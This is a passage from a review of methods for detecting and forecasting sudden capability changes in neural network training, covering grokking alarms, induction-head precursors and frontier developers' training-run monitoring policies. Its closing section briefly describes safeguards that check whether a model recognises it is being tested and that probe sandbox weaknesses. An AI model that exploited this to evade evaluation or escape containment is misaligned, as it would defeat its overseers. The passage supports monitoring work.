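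Researchers also have some freedom in how they match the stages to changes in the model. Hoogland and colleagues already knew the stage boundaries when they looked for changes, and many metrics could move within any long interval while a small network is still learning. They describe the match as rough and have not shown that changes in the LLC and changes in the model cause one another. Still, the parts of the induction circuit appeared in an order consistent with what was already known about it, which would be unlikely if the boundaries were arbitrary. Hoogland and colleagues can't yet explain why the LLC fell in stage LM3, while previous-token heads were forming.

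A companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, adds a second general method called essential dynamics. The method is to record the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, compress these records to a few dimensions that keep about 70% of their variance, and look for turning points in the resulting path. In the language model, two turning points matched recognisable skills, one of them induction. According to the post, a random walk produces similar curves, so only turning points that appear consistently from several angles count.

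### Dividing a run into hidden states

Another approach is to combine many cheap statistics and let an algorithm divide the run. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compute 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They then fit a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unseen states. Let $s_t$ be the state at checkpoint $t$ and $z_t$ the list of statistics there. The model gives a whole run the probability

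$$p(z,s) = \prod_t p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\; \mathcal{N}(z_t;\, \mu_{s_t}, \Sigma_{s_t})$$

The first factor is the chance of moving to another state or staying in the same one. The second is a bell curve centred on $\mu$, the typical statistics of the current state, with spread $\Sigma$. A criterion that penalises extra states determines how many there are. The result is a map of the states and the routes that different runs take between them.

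Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on modular addition that differed only in their seed, and some generalised thousands of epochs (passes over the training data) earlier than others. The fast runs went directly from the first state to the final one, while slower runs passed through one or two others. At the first change of state, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations in the fast runs and by either 0.59 or 2.08 in the slow ones, depending on the route. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and the runs that spend longer in it take longer to generalise.

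The share of a run spent in each state explains almost all the variation in when the networks generalised. A poster by Hu and colleagues gives an $R^2$ of 0.977 for modular addition and 0.961 for sparse parity, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Such a close fit is less surprising if the final state begins when the network generalises, because the share of the run spent in earlier states then gives the time of generalisation almost by definition. The fit shows that states computed from the weights alone correspond to behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the timing, and Hu and colleagues state explicitly in the paper that it is not forecasting.

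States are also a poor test of whether a change was sudden. The method divided the training of forty image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into a chain of states even though the classifiers learned smoothly. In modular addition, the training loss fell abruptly when the network memorised its examples, but this happened entirely within the first state, so no new state marked it.

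Hu and colleagues also found that the variation between runs depends on how the network is built. When they trained the image classifier without two standard features that stabilise training, its runs began to take different routes. Adding stabilising features to the grokking networks greatly shortened the delay between memorising and generalising. Large models normally have such features, so long plateaus followed by jumps may be less typical of them than experiments on small models suggest.

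*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same 14 statistics to language-model training, to compare runs that use different data orders. It divides training into five states, a number determined by selection criteria, and treats this as a coarse division for comparing how long each run spends in each state.

### Comparing 53 measures

Researchers have mostly tested general measures one at a time, on tasks where they already knew what to expect. For example, *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a ratio that marks both the move to generalisation and the later settling of a network trained on addition modulo 37. Accuracy reached its maximum almost at once in that experiment, so it could not separate the later phases. A result like this gives little evidence of whether another measure would have done as well.

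*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares 53 such measures. It fits hidden Markov models to each measure's values over training and checks how well the models recover the known phases. The two tasks are modular addition and a multilingual version of it, in which changing each language's share of the data moves the transitions closer together or further apart.

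Once the transitions overlapped, recovery got worse for all 53 measures. Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC were the most consistent of the better performers. Prediction entropy measures how undecided the network is. If it gives answer $c$ a probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is 4.7 nats for an even spread over 113 answers and 0 for complete certainty. Effective dimension estimates how many independent directions the network's activations vary along.

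Entropy takes by far the least computation of the three. It needs only the network's ordinary outputs, with no labels, while an LLC estimate takes thousands of extra gradient computations at every checkpoint. If both detect transitions well, the extra computation is hard to justify for detection alone, though it may still be worthwhile for measuring complexity. Entropy's weakness is that it can also fall when a network becomes certain of a wrong answer.

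Recovery also got worse when the hidden Markov model was fitted directly to validation accuracy. Accuracy is the behaviour that changes in a transition, so a method that can find the phases at all should find them there. The paper suggests that its own framework may be limited. The comparison therefore can't show that the measures themselves miss overlapping transitions, because a better way of dividing the curves might recover those transitions.

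A more basic problem is that a single number for the whole network mixes everything the network is learning, much as the average loss does. Suppose two skills each take 400 steps to learn. If they start 1,000 steps apart, a measure that responds to both shows two climbs with a flat stretch between them. If they start 100 steps apart, it shows one climb of 500 steps. A large language model learns many things at once, so Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to produce separate plateaus in the LLC. They point to later work that measures the LLC of one part of a network, or on one kind of data, which gives a finer picture but requires someone to choose the parts and the data.

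### Separating the representation from the readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network at its last layer:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

The encoder $\phi$ turns an input into a list of activations, called its representation, and the readout $W$ turns the representation into a score for each answer. On this account, grokking happens because the readout quickly adapts to the training examples, while the encoder slowly builds a representation that would also work for new ones.

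Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension. They group the activations by correct answer, project them onto a random set of $N$ dimensions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the groups. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest $N$ for which this works at least half the time. A lower value means a better-organised representation.

They trained multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks) and transformers on modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. In every combination they report, the critical dimension was already falling before test accuracy began to rise. About 20% to 80% of the total fall came before that point when measured on training examples, and about 5% to 50% when measured on test examples. This supports the claim of hidden progress, but where only 5% of the fall on test examples came early, nearly all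 of it came during or after the jump in accuracy.

The critical dimension also fell gradually, which Chou and colleagues present as evidence against a sudden start to representation learning. A steady decline has no obvious point at which to expect the jump, so the critical dimension is more useful for tracking progress than for warning of the jump. They also measured the gap between how well the activations match the correct answers on training examples and on test examples. This gap was large before generalisation began, disappeared as grokking finished, and stayed much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

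The measures can also show that a representation is not improving even when the accuracy curve looks like grokking. An earlier study had reported grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after enlarging the initial weights more than fourfold and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation got worse during the long plateau. A simple classifier trained on the activations became less accurate, and the critical dimension rose. Final test accuracy was only about 80%, while a standard older method reaches nearly 98%. With ordinary initial weights and the full data, the delay disappeared.

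These measures don't use the trigonometric structure that the progress measures for modular addition depend on, but they do use the correct answers, so they are general only in a limited sense. Someone has to supply labelled examples, and there are none for a skill that nobody has named. In next-token prediction, the text itself supplies the labels, but a language model may have 50,000 possible tokens, while the largest of the three grokking tasks had 120 possible answers. Some of the measures also move in opposite directions in different architectures. For example, the alignment between the centres of the groups rose in the perceptrons and fell in the transformers, so a rule learned on one architecture could be backwards on another.

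### Counting transitions in image classifiers

A general measure that didn't identify single changes might still be useful if the number of changes predicted how good the finished model would be. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) tests this idea on ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The networks had already been trained on a large image collection, and Jithendrakumar trained them further on smaller ones.

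He measures class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies between classes rather than within them. He counts a transition whenever separability in any monitored layer changes by more than 5% of its starting value from one measurement to the next. He then compares this count with final test accuracy over 75 runs. The table gives correlations, where −1 means that accuracy falls exactly linearly as the other number rises and 0 means no linear relation. CIFAR-10-C uses corrupted photographs to test a network trained on clean ones.

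| Test set | Transition count | Number of layers | Transition count, within each architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.84 | −0.93 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.87 | −0.86 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | −0.45 | −0.87 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

The correlations between transitions and accuracy on the two CIFAR sets mostly reflect the choice of network. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer networks averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while the 101-layer networks averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0% accuracy. The number of layers predicts accuracy about as well as the number of transitions does, or better. Among networks of the same architecture, none of the correlations is statistically significant. Jithendrakumar reports a significant result for CIFAR-100 when he treats the effect of depth as linear, but he doesn't claim it under the stricter comparison, which has only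 15 runs.

His count of transitions is also weak evidence of sudden reorganisation. He measured separability every 5 epochs in runs of 50 epochs, so a run could have at most about ten transitions. The deepest networks averaged 8.7, which means that nearly every interval counted as a transition, as it would if the change were continuous.

### Whether internal change comes first

Proponents of general measures argue that test performance lags behind changes inside the network, so a measure that responds to the mechanism should change earlier. Some of Hoogland's results fit this argument. During stage LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal state, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The LLC reached its next plateau at step 6,500, and induction heads formed only after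 step 8,500.

But those dates come from a finished curve. The smoothing uses measurements from both sides of each point, and a plateau is recognisable only after the curve has left it. An observer at step 6,500 would have seen the LLC level off without knowing whether it was about to rise, fall or stay there. If the turn took 1,000 steps to become clear, half of the 2,000-step gap would be gone. Hoogland and colleagues did not set an alarm rule in advance or count false alarms, and a test of a warning needs both. Their results show that the LLC reflects development, but leave open whether it can give advance warning of changes.

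Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, makes a stronger claim about timing, using the updates that training applies to the weights. He stacks the last 10 to 30 or so updates in a matrix $X$ and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the strength of movement along each main direction. The measure depends on where the largest ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{k+1}}$$

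falls, since this separates the few dominant directions from the rest. Xu predicts a transition when the gap between them opens or closes. He reports that such changes came before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, and in 1 of 24 runs without it.

Comparing runs with and without weight decay can mislead, because weight decay alters every update. A signal that appears only with weight decay might reflect the weight decay rather than the approach of generalisation. A better comparison would use runs with the same settings, some of which generalise and some of which do not. Promising signals can fail such tests, and one probe that needed no labels has already failed when researchers tried to confirm it, as the next section describes.

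### Identifying what changed

Even a general measure that changed exactly when a capability appeared would not identify the capability, because very different changes can have the same effect on a single number. With three weights, a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, where the third weight is unused, has an LLC of 1. So does a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$, where all three weights matter. A network could therefore replace one mechanism with another of equal complexity without changing the LLC.

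The size of a change in the LLC doesn't show how important the change is either. The LLC depends on how many weights the network uses and how it uses them, and a dangerous skill might need few new weights if it combines abilities that the model already has. In the language model, large changes in the LLC occurred as the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. The direction of a change isn't enough to judge its importance, since the LLC fell both when the regression model lost some of its robustness and when the language model was building part of a useful circuit.

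Some general measures, such as an LLC computed for one attention head or on computer code alone, can suggest where to look. Hoogland and colleagues still needed tailored metrics to interpret every stage they could explain, and they found no significant change in stages LM5 and LR5. Someone alerted by a general measure during a run also has to choose which capabilities to test, with less time. If they don't test the new capability, they will know only that the network has changed.

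## Forecasting a transition before it happens

Several studies have tried to forecast transitions, most of them cases of grokking, but few have counted false alarms.

### Scoring a forecast

Besides the lead time and false-alarm rate already described, Howe's protocol has conditions that make it harder to get good numbers by accident.

The event being forecast needs to be defined by an absolute threshold. Howe at first dated a capability from the point where a run reached half its own maximum score, but in one case an outlier late in training raised the maximum, which moved the date. An observer also wouldn't know the maximum during the run. An alarm raised after the event has no lead time, and an event without an alarm counts as a miss.

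An alarm in a negative run may be correct, because some negative runs would have acquired the capability with more training. Others have learned a structure that doesn't lead to the capability. To get unambiguous cases, Howe also trains models that can't acquire the capability because their data or architecture lacks something it requires.

The number of negative runs matters too. If an alarm goes off in a share $q$ of all negative runs, the chance that it stays silent in $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty is therefore

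$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 45% for 5 negative runs, 26% for 10 and 9% for 33. A perfect record on ten runs is compatible with a rather bad alarm.

Howe reports the lead and a rank correlation, which is 1 if the alarms come in the same order as the events and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

A useful forecast also gives an interval in which the transition is expected. Howe uses split-conformal calibration, which measures forecasting errors on one group of runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover the required share of them. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the standard formula uses the largest of the 15 errors. The coverage guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the calibration runs, so the forecaster has to measure coverage on new runs. In a blind test, the forecaster fixes every threshold and constant before the test runs exist, then scores those runs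 once.

### Warnings of grokking

Grokking is an obvious target for forecasts because the wait can be so long. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, wanted to avoid long runs that would never generalise. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on the composition of permutations, and noticed that the learning curves of networks that grokked tended to oscillate. To measure this in the training loss, they remove its slow trend and compute the energy of the remainder $\tilde L$, either directly or from its Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which splits the curve into waves of different frequencies $\omega$:

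$$E = \int \tilde L(t)^2\,dt \;\propto\; \int \big|\mathcal{F}(\tilde L)(\omega)\big|^2\,d\omega$$

They computed this energy over the first 400 steps for a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and compared it with validation accuracy at step 10,000. The two maps look similar. One of their networks reached full validation accuracy at about step 7,000, so a correct prediction at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps earlier.

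The energy is meant to predict whether a network will grok, not when. It is unclear how much it adds to a prediction based on the training settings alone, since learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of grokking. Comparing runs with the same settings and different seeds would show whether the energy still predicts grokking when the settings are fixed. Some of the runs classed as negative might also have grokked later. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve to the time that networks needed to generalise, and classed a run as negative if it had still not generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted time.

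#### Loss-landscape geometry

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal based on the order of the training batches. The software takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, goes back, and takes them in the opposite order. If the loss surface has no curvature, both orders lead to the same weights. The commutator defect measures how far apart they end up:

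$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the weights after each order, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two batches, and $\eta$ is the step size. The alarm goes off when the median of several measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of parentheses and outputs how many are open at each position. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and never went off in the twelfth. On Dyck, it went off before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. Across both tasks, the alarm preceded grokking by 200 to 112,000 steps.

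These leads are long, but the alarm contains little information about timing, as runs that differ only in their seed show:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

Xu fits a power law relating the lead to the time of grokking and concludes that slow runs get proportionally more warning. But the lead is the time of grokking minus the time of the alarm. If the alarm always goes off early, the lead nearly equals the time of grokking, and a power law will fit well whatever the signal measures. The law also fails for slow runs. For SCAN it gives the lead as $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which the network groks. The slowest run grokked at step 115,000, so the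 law predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

The more serious gap is in the evidence on false alarms. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the runs grokked, whether or not the alarm went off. In a companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained networks on six operations modulo 97. Four grokked, with leads of 600 to 1,600 steps at the standard learning rate. On the two that did not, the defect still grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold part of the alarm criterion. Xu calls the rise necessary but not sufficient. Suppressing part of the weight updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task, which supports a causal role for the curvature. But an alarm that also responds to networks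 that never grok is not enough to predict grokking.

#### Separation between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at the activations just before the last layer. They should form a separate cluster for each correct answer once the network has found a general solution. ILDR stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio:

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between cluster centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}}$$

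The measure uses held-out examples, so memorising the training set doesn't raise it. However, it requires the correct answers to those examples. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one seed and kept it fixed afterwards.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, grokking occurred between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier, or 950 on average. The rank correlation between alarm and grokking steps, calculated from the published step numbers, is about 0.89, so this alarm helps predict when grokking will occur, unlike Xu's alarm on Dyck. The overall size of the weights, an older indicator, crossed its threshold only after grokking in all eight runs.

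Single runs on other tasks gave longer leads, with 2,900 steps out of 9,100 on division and 14,800 out of 20,200 on the composition of permutations. When Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the pairs instead of 30%, the leads were −500 and 0 steps. Golwala attributes this to the clusters forming at the same time as the ability when data is plentiful. But those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the alarm can't go off until it has measured its baseline at step 3,000, so it couldn't have given a useful warning even if the clusters had formed earlier.

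The alarm is less useful for predicting how long the rest of the transition will take. In five runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. Grokking is also not certain after an alarm. When Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold at the alarm, two of three networks failed to grok within 20,000 steps. Golwala did not test the alarm on tasks that networks never grok, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

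### Forecasts that failed their tests

Howe's own work on grokking shows how much difference such tests make. It uses 466 runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST digits, including some in which interventions changed the time of generalisation by a factor of up to 100.

Forecasts worked well while conditions stayed the same. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe tuned it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, its lead collapsed. It had relied on signals based on the size of the weights to limit false alarms, and the interventions altered those signals. A simpler probe of the network's representation kept leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but tended to give false alarms where negative runs resembled successful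 ones. Howe then combined a probe of this kind with a permitted range for the size of the weights, taken from earlier work on the mechanism rather than fitted to these runs. This version gave a lead of 12,400 steps under the same change of conditions and missed no event.

On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms within the 5% limit. Some networks that did not generalise had formed the structure that generalisation needs, but something else prevented it. These networks showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before their transitions.

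Howe also tried a more general probe, which used the spectrum of the network's internals and needed no labels. In the first validation it gave a lead of 34,200 steps. In the preregistered confirmation it gave false alarms on new negative runs, and closer inspection showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention. Interventions change when a network generalises, so a signal that responds to them can seem to predict generalisation.

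### Induction in small language models

Howe's main experiment concerns induction heads. The alarm uses the previous-token head, which may form first because it supplies the information an induction head needs.

Howe trained 45 transformers on an artificial language in which each token depends on the previous one and earlier stretches of text repeat at varying distances. Thirty models had two layers and identical settings, differing only in their seed. Ten more were trained on the same language without repetition, so that induction would not help. The last five had a single layer, which makes induction impossible.

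The event occurred when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text was at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer gave about a tenth of its attention to the preceding token (a previous-token score of 0.10).

All 30 two-layer models acquired induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off 825 to 1,125 steps before the event, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to the event. The rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and the event was 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). Howe compared it with an alarm on the training loss, using the best threshold in hindsight, 2.077 nats. The loss alarm ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the event. The early, gradual improvement in the models' predictions of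 repeated text did not help predict the timing of the event, with a rank correlation of −0.03.

None of the 15 negative runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition, which would have caused false alarms. They did not form, because in this language the current token is enough to predict the next one.

Howe used the first 15 seeds to set an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It covered all 15 of the remaining events. Howe then froze the rule and ran two blind tests under new conditions:

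| Test | What changed | Events inside the interval | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 975 (all 30 runs) | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

These are good results, and they should be compared with a forecast that ignores the individual run. Someone who knew how long earlier seeds had taken could have predicted a transition between steps 5,650 and 7,400 and been right for all 30 runs. The alarm narrows this range from 1,750 steps to 300.

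#### Public checkpoints

Howe also looked for the same order of events in larger models trained on real text. These came from Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers have released checkpoints from the middle of training. Howe examined five Pythia runs, with models of 70 to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, but the induction score was 0.019 and the advantage on repeated text was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage was 9.7 nats.

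In the first OLMo generation, the precursor was present at 8 billion tokens and the capability at 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present at 1 billion and the capability at the next checkpoint, 21 billion. The precursor came first in all seven runs, but the gaps between checkpoints are too wide to show by how much. In OLMo-2, the lead could be anything up to about 20 billion tokens, or more if the precursor formed before the first billion.

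These checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual runs. All five Pythia models had the same batch and context sizes and acquired induction at the same checkpoint, so there was no difference in timing to predict.

### A language that caused false alarms

The alarm had raised no false positives on negative runs, but this depended on the language, where previous-token heads were useful only with repetition. Howe therefore designed a language in which these heads are useful because the probabilities for the next token depend on the last two tokens instead of one. Howe predicted that the alarm would fail there, and it did. The previous-token score crossed the threshold in each of ten runs where induction could not form, between steps 650 and 4,400.

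A precursor can appear without the transition following it. Induction in these models requires a previous-token head, but the head also has other uses, and a model may develop one for those uses alone. A precursor gives few false alarms only if the model has little other use for it, which depends on the training data.

Howe had specified a fix in advance, which was to raise the alarm only when the previous-token score and the early improvement on repeated text both crossed their thresholds at the same evaluation. Neither signal is reliable alone, since the improvement on repeated text also produced brief false alarms in two runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the new language or in the ten runs without repetition in the first language. In ten successful runs of the new language, it ranked the events perfectly and preceded them by 1,525 to 2,100 steps,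 with a median of 1,900. An alarm based on the first signs of the induction head itself ranked them nearly as well (0.988) and also gave no false alarms, but its lead was only 550 steps.

Earlier versions of the new language failed. In one, the pattern was too hard to learn, so the models would have gained nothing by forming previous-token heads. In another, there was so much else to learn that induction did not appear within the planned training time. Howe tested only one kind of trap, so other uses for the same head could still produce alarms that the combined rule doesn't filter out.

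### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The interval of 825 to 1,125 steps held in both blind tests because the changes happened to have little effect on the speed of learning. The gap between alarm and event grew 2.27-fold when Howe halved the learning rate and 2.35-fold when Howe halved the batch size, so the fixed interval would have failed in both cases.

The proportion was more stable. Across 80 runs, which covered both kinds of language and event times that differed 3-fold, the alarm came after 73.9% to 89.8% of the steps leading up to the event, with a median of 84.3%. Turning these fractions upside down gives Howe's final rule:

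$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \;\le\; t_{\text{event}} \;\le\; 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts that the event will occur 550 to 1,800 steps later, between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The best single guess is about step 5,950.

The proportional rule holds in more settings than the fixed rule, but its intervals are wider. For the same alarm, the fixed rule gives an interval from step 5,825 to step 6,125, a quarter as wide as the proportional one. In the original configuration, a typical alarm at step 5,500 gives a proportional interval of about 1,400 steps, not much narrower than the 1,750-step range in which all 30 events fell. The proportional rule is therefore most useful when the settings are new and nobody knows how long induction usually takes.

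Howe noticed the proportion only after looking at the 80 runs, so it needed its own blind test. In five new runs with a learning rate the study had not used, all five events fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and new negative runs gave no false alarms. Five successes are weak evidence of coverage, because a rule that covers only 55% of events would pass the same test one time in twenty. Howe can't explain why the proportion is near 84%, but suggests that induction may have to compete with other things the model is learning. Without an explanation, there is no reason to expect the same proportion for another capability.

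### How far to trust the result

Howe lists no institution, and the work appears not to have been peer reviewed. The preregistration consists of time-stamped entries in Howe's own public code repository, so no independent body holds the record. But the code and data are public, and Howe ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card, so replicating them would take few resources.

The preprint is unusually open about its shortcomings. Howe had required the event times of the 30 runs to differ by a factor of at least 1.3, and they barely met this requirement, differing by a factor of 1.31. Howe had also planned to use only rank correlation for the comparison with the loss curve, which ended in a tie, and added lead time afterwards. Lead time was clearly the better measure, and the later blind tests do not depend on the change. But Howe did not predict the often-repeated contrast between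 lead times of 975 and 50 steps.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* has a narrower scope than its title suggests. Every forecast in a language model concerned induction, whose mechanism Olsson and colleagues had already worked out, and every scored run used a small transformer and an artificial language. The evidence from natural text shows only the order of two events. Howe says the paper doesn't establish whether the method would work on the largest models, partly because most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Within its scope, the experiment is the best evidence so far that an internal signal can give real advance warning of a transition when the loss curve gives almost none.

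### Predicting the timing from the settings

Some of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, all trained on natural text. If $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each text, induction heads begin to form after about

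$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training steps. Larger batches and longer texts both reduce the number of steps, though not in proportion, so the number of *tokens* needed goes up. Model size made no measurable difference.

For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,900 steps, and the average over three seeds was about 3,200. For batches of 128, it gives about 1,350 steps, which is about 40% too late, since the average was about 970. The formula's forecasts are rougher than Howe's intervals, but they are available before training starts.

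Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed timing, which overstates the formula's precision. For this correlation they measured timing in tokens, which multiplies both the prediction and the observation by the batch and context sizes. Those sizes vary so widely that predicted and observed timing would correlate strongly even if the formula were mediocre. Their cross-validation is a better guide. When they predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation. Above 350 million parameters, all the evidence comes from Pythia models with a single batch size and context length. This evidence supports the claim that model size doesn't matter, but it can't show whether the two exponents hold for larger models.

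The effect of context length may be specific to natural text. In Muşat and colleagues' theory of a minimal induction task, longer contexts instead delay the induction head. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. They suggest that a longer text provides more tokens and repeated pairs to learn from but makes the right earlier token harder to find. In their natural-text experiments, the first effect was stronger.

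The formula applies only if induction heads form. They never formed in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, so Aoyama and colleagues left those models out of the fit. In a separate experiment with 60 models, they varied how often a token reappears in the text and how reliably it is followed by the same token as before. Both had to be high enough for induction heads to form, and reliability mattered more. For example, if 10% of tokens are reappearances, their fitted curve gives a strong induction head (a prefix-matching score of 0.5) when about 37% of those are followed by the same token as before. Howe's models without repetition are the extreme case, because they had nothing to learn from copying.

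*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* has had more outside scrutiny than Howe's work, since it is in the programme of ICML 2026, a peer-reviewed conference. The two studies mostly complement each other. The formula predicts the same emergence time for every seed, while Howe's alarm predicts how runs with the same settings will differ. Those differences are fairly small. In the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation was about 2% to 16% of the time to emergence. Much of the uncertainty for a new configuration therefore comes from not knowing how fast it learns, and a few trial runs with the same settings would reduce that uncertainty without measuring anything inside the model.

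Both methods depend on earlier runs in which induction appeared. Aoyama and colleagues needed 35 models to fit their formula, and Howe needed 15 runs to set the first interval and 80 to find the proportion.

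## Monitoring a large training run

The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) has only a single run to monitor, with its logs, checkpoints and whatever tests are ready, and can't train 35 copies to fit a formula. The experiments on small models tested for new abilities, whereas most of the monitoring that companies have described checks for bad behaviour.

### What developers require of themselves

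Twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These policies typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows why tests during training matter. If a model reaches a capability threshold called High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model in development reaches the threshold called Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This second rule works only if someone notices during the training run that the model has crossed the threshold.

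OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces the attempts that score well. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

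According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include live monitoring that aims to miss as little as possible, and alerts that can call a person and pause the run automatically. Developers should also track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds for this. The guidelines use checkpoints as attackers to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments (sandboxes) that contain the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any of them could veto the run, and that a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases had already been introduced, and that a safety review takes place before a model moves from one stage of development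 to the next.

OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. Nearly all the experiments on sudden changes used networks that learn from fixed examples, by predicting the next token or the right answer, so it is unclear how much of their evidence applies to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI (2026) presents a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an explanation of how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Some risk assessment may take place during development, but the processes in the framework apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI will reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most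 capable models. Such a review can keep a report current, but it is too infrequent to catch a change that takes a few hundred training steps.

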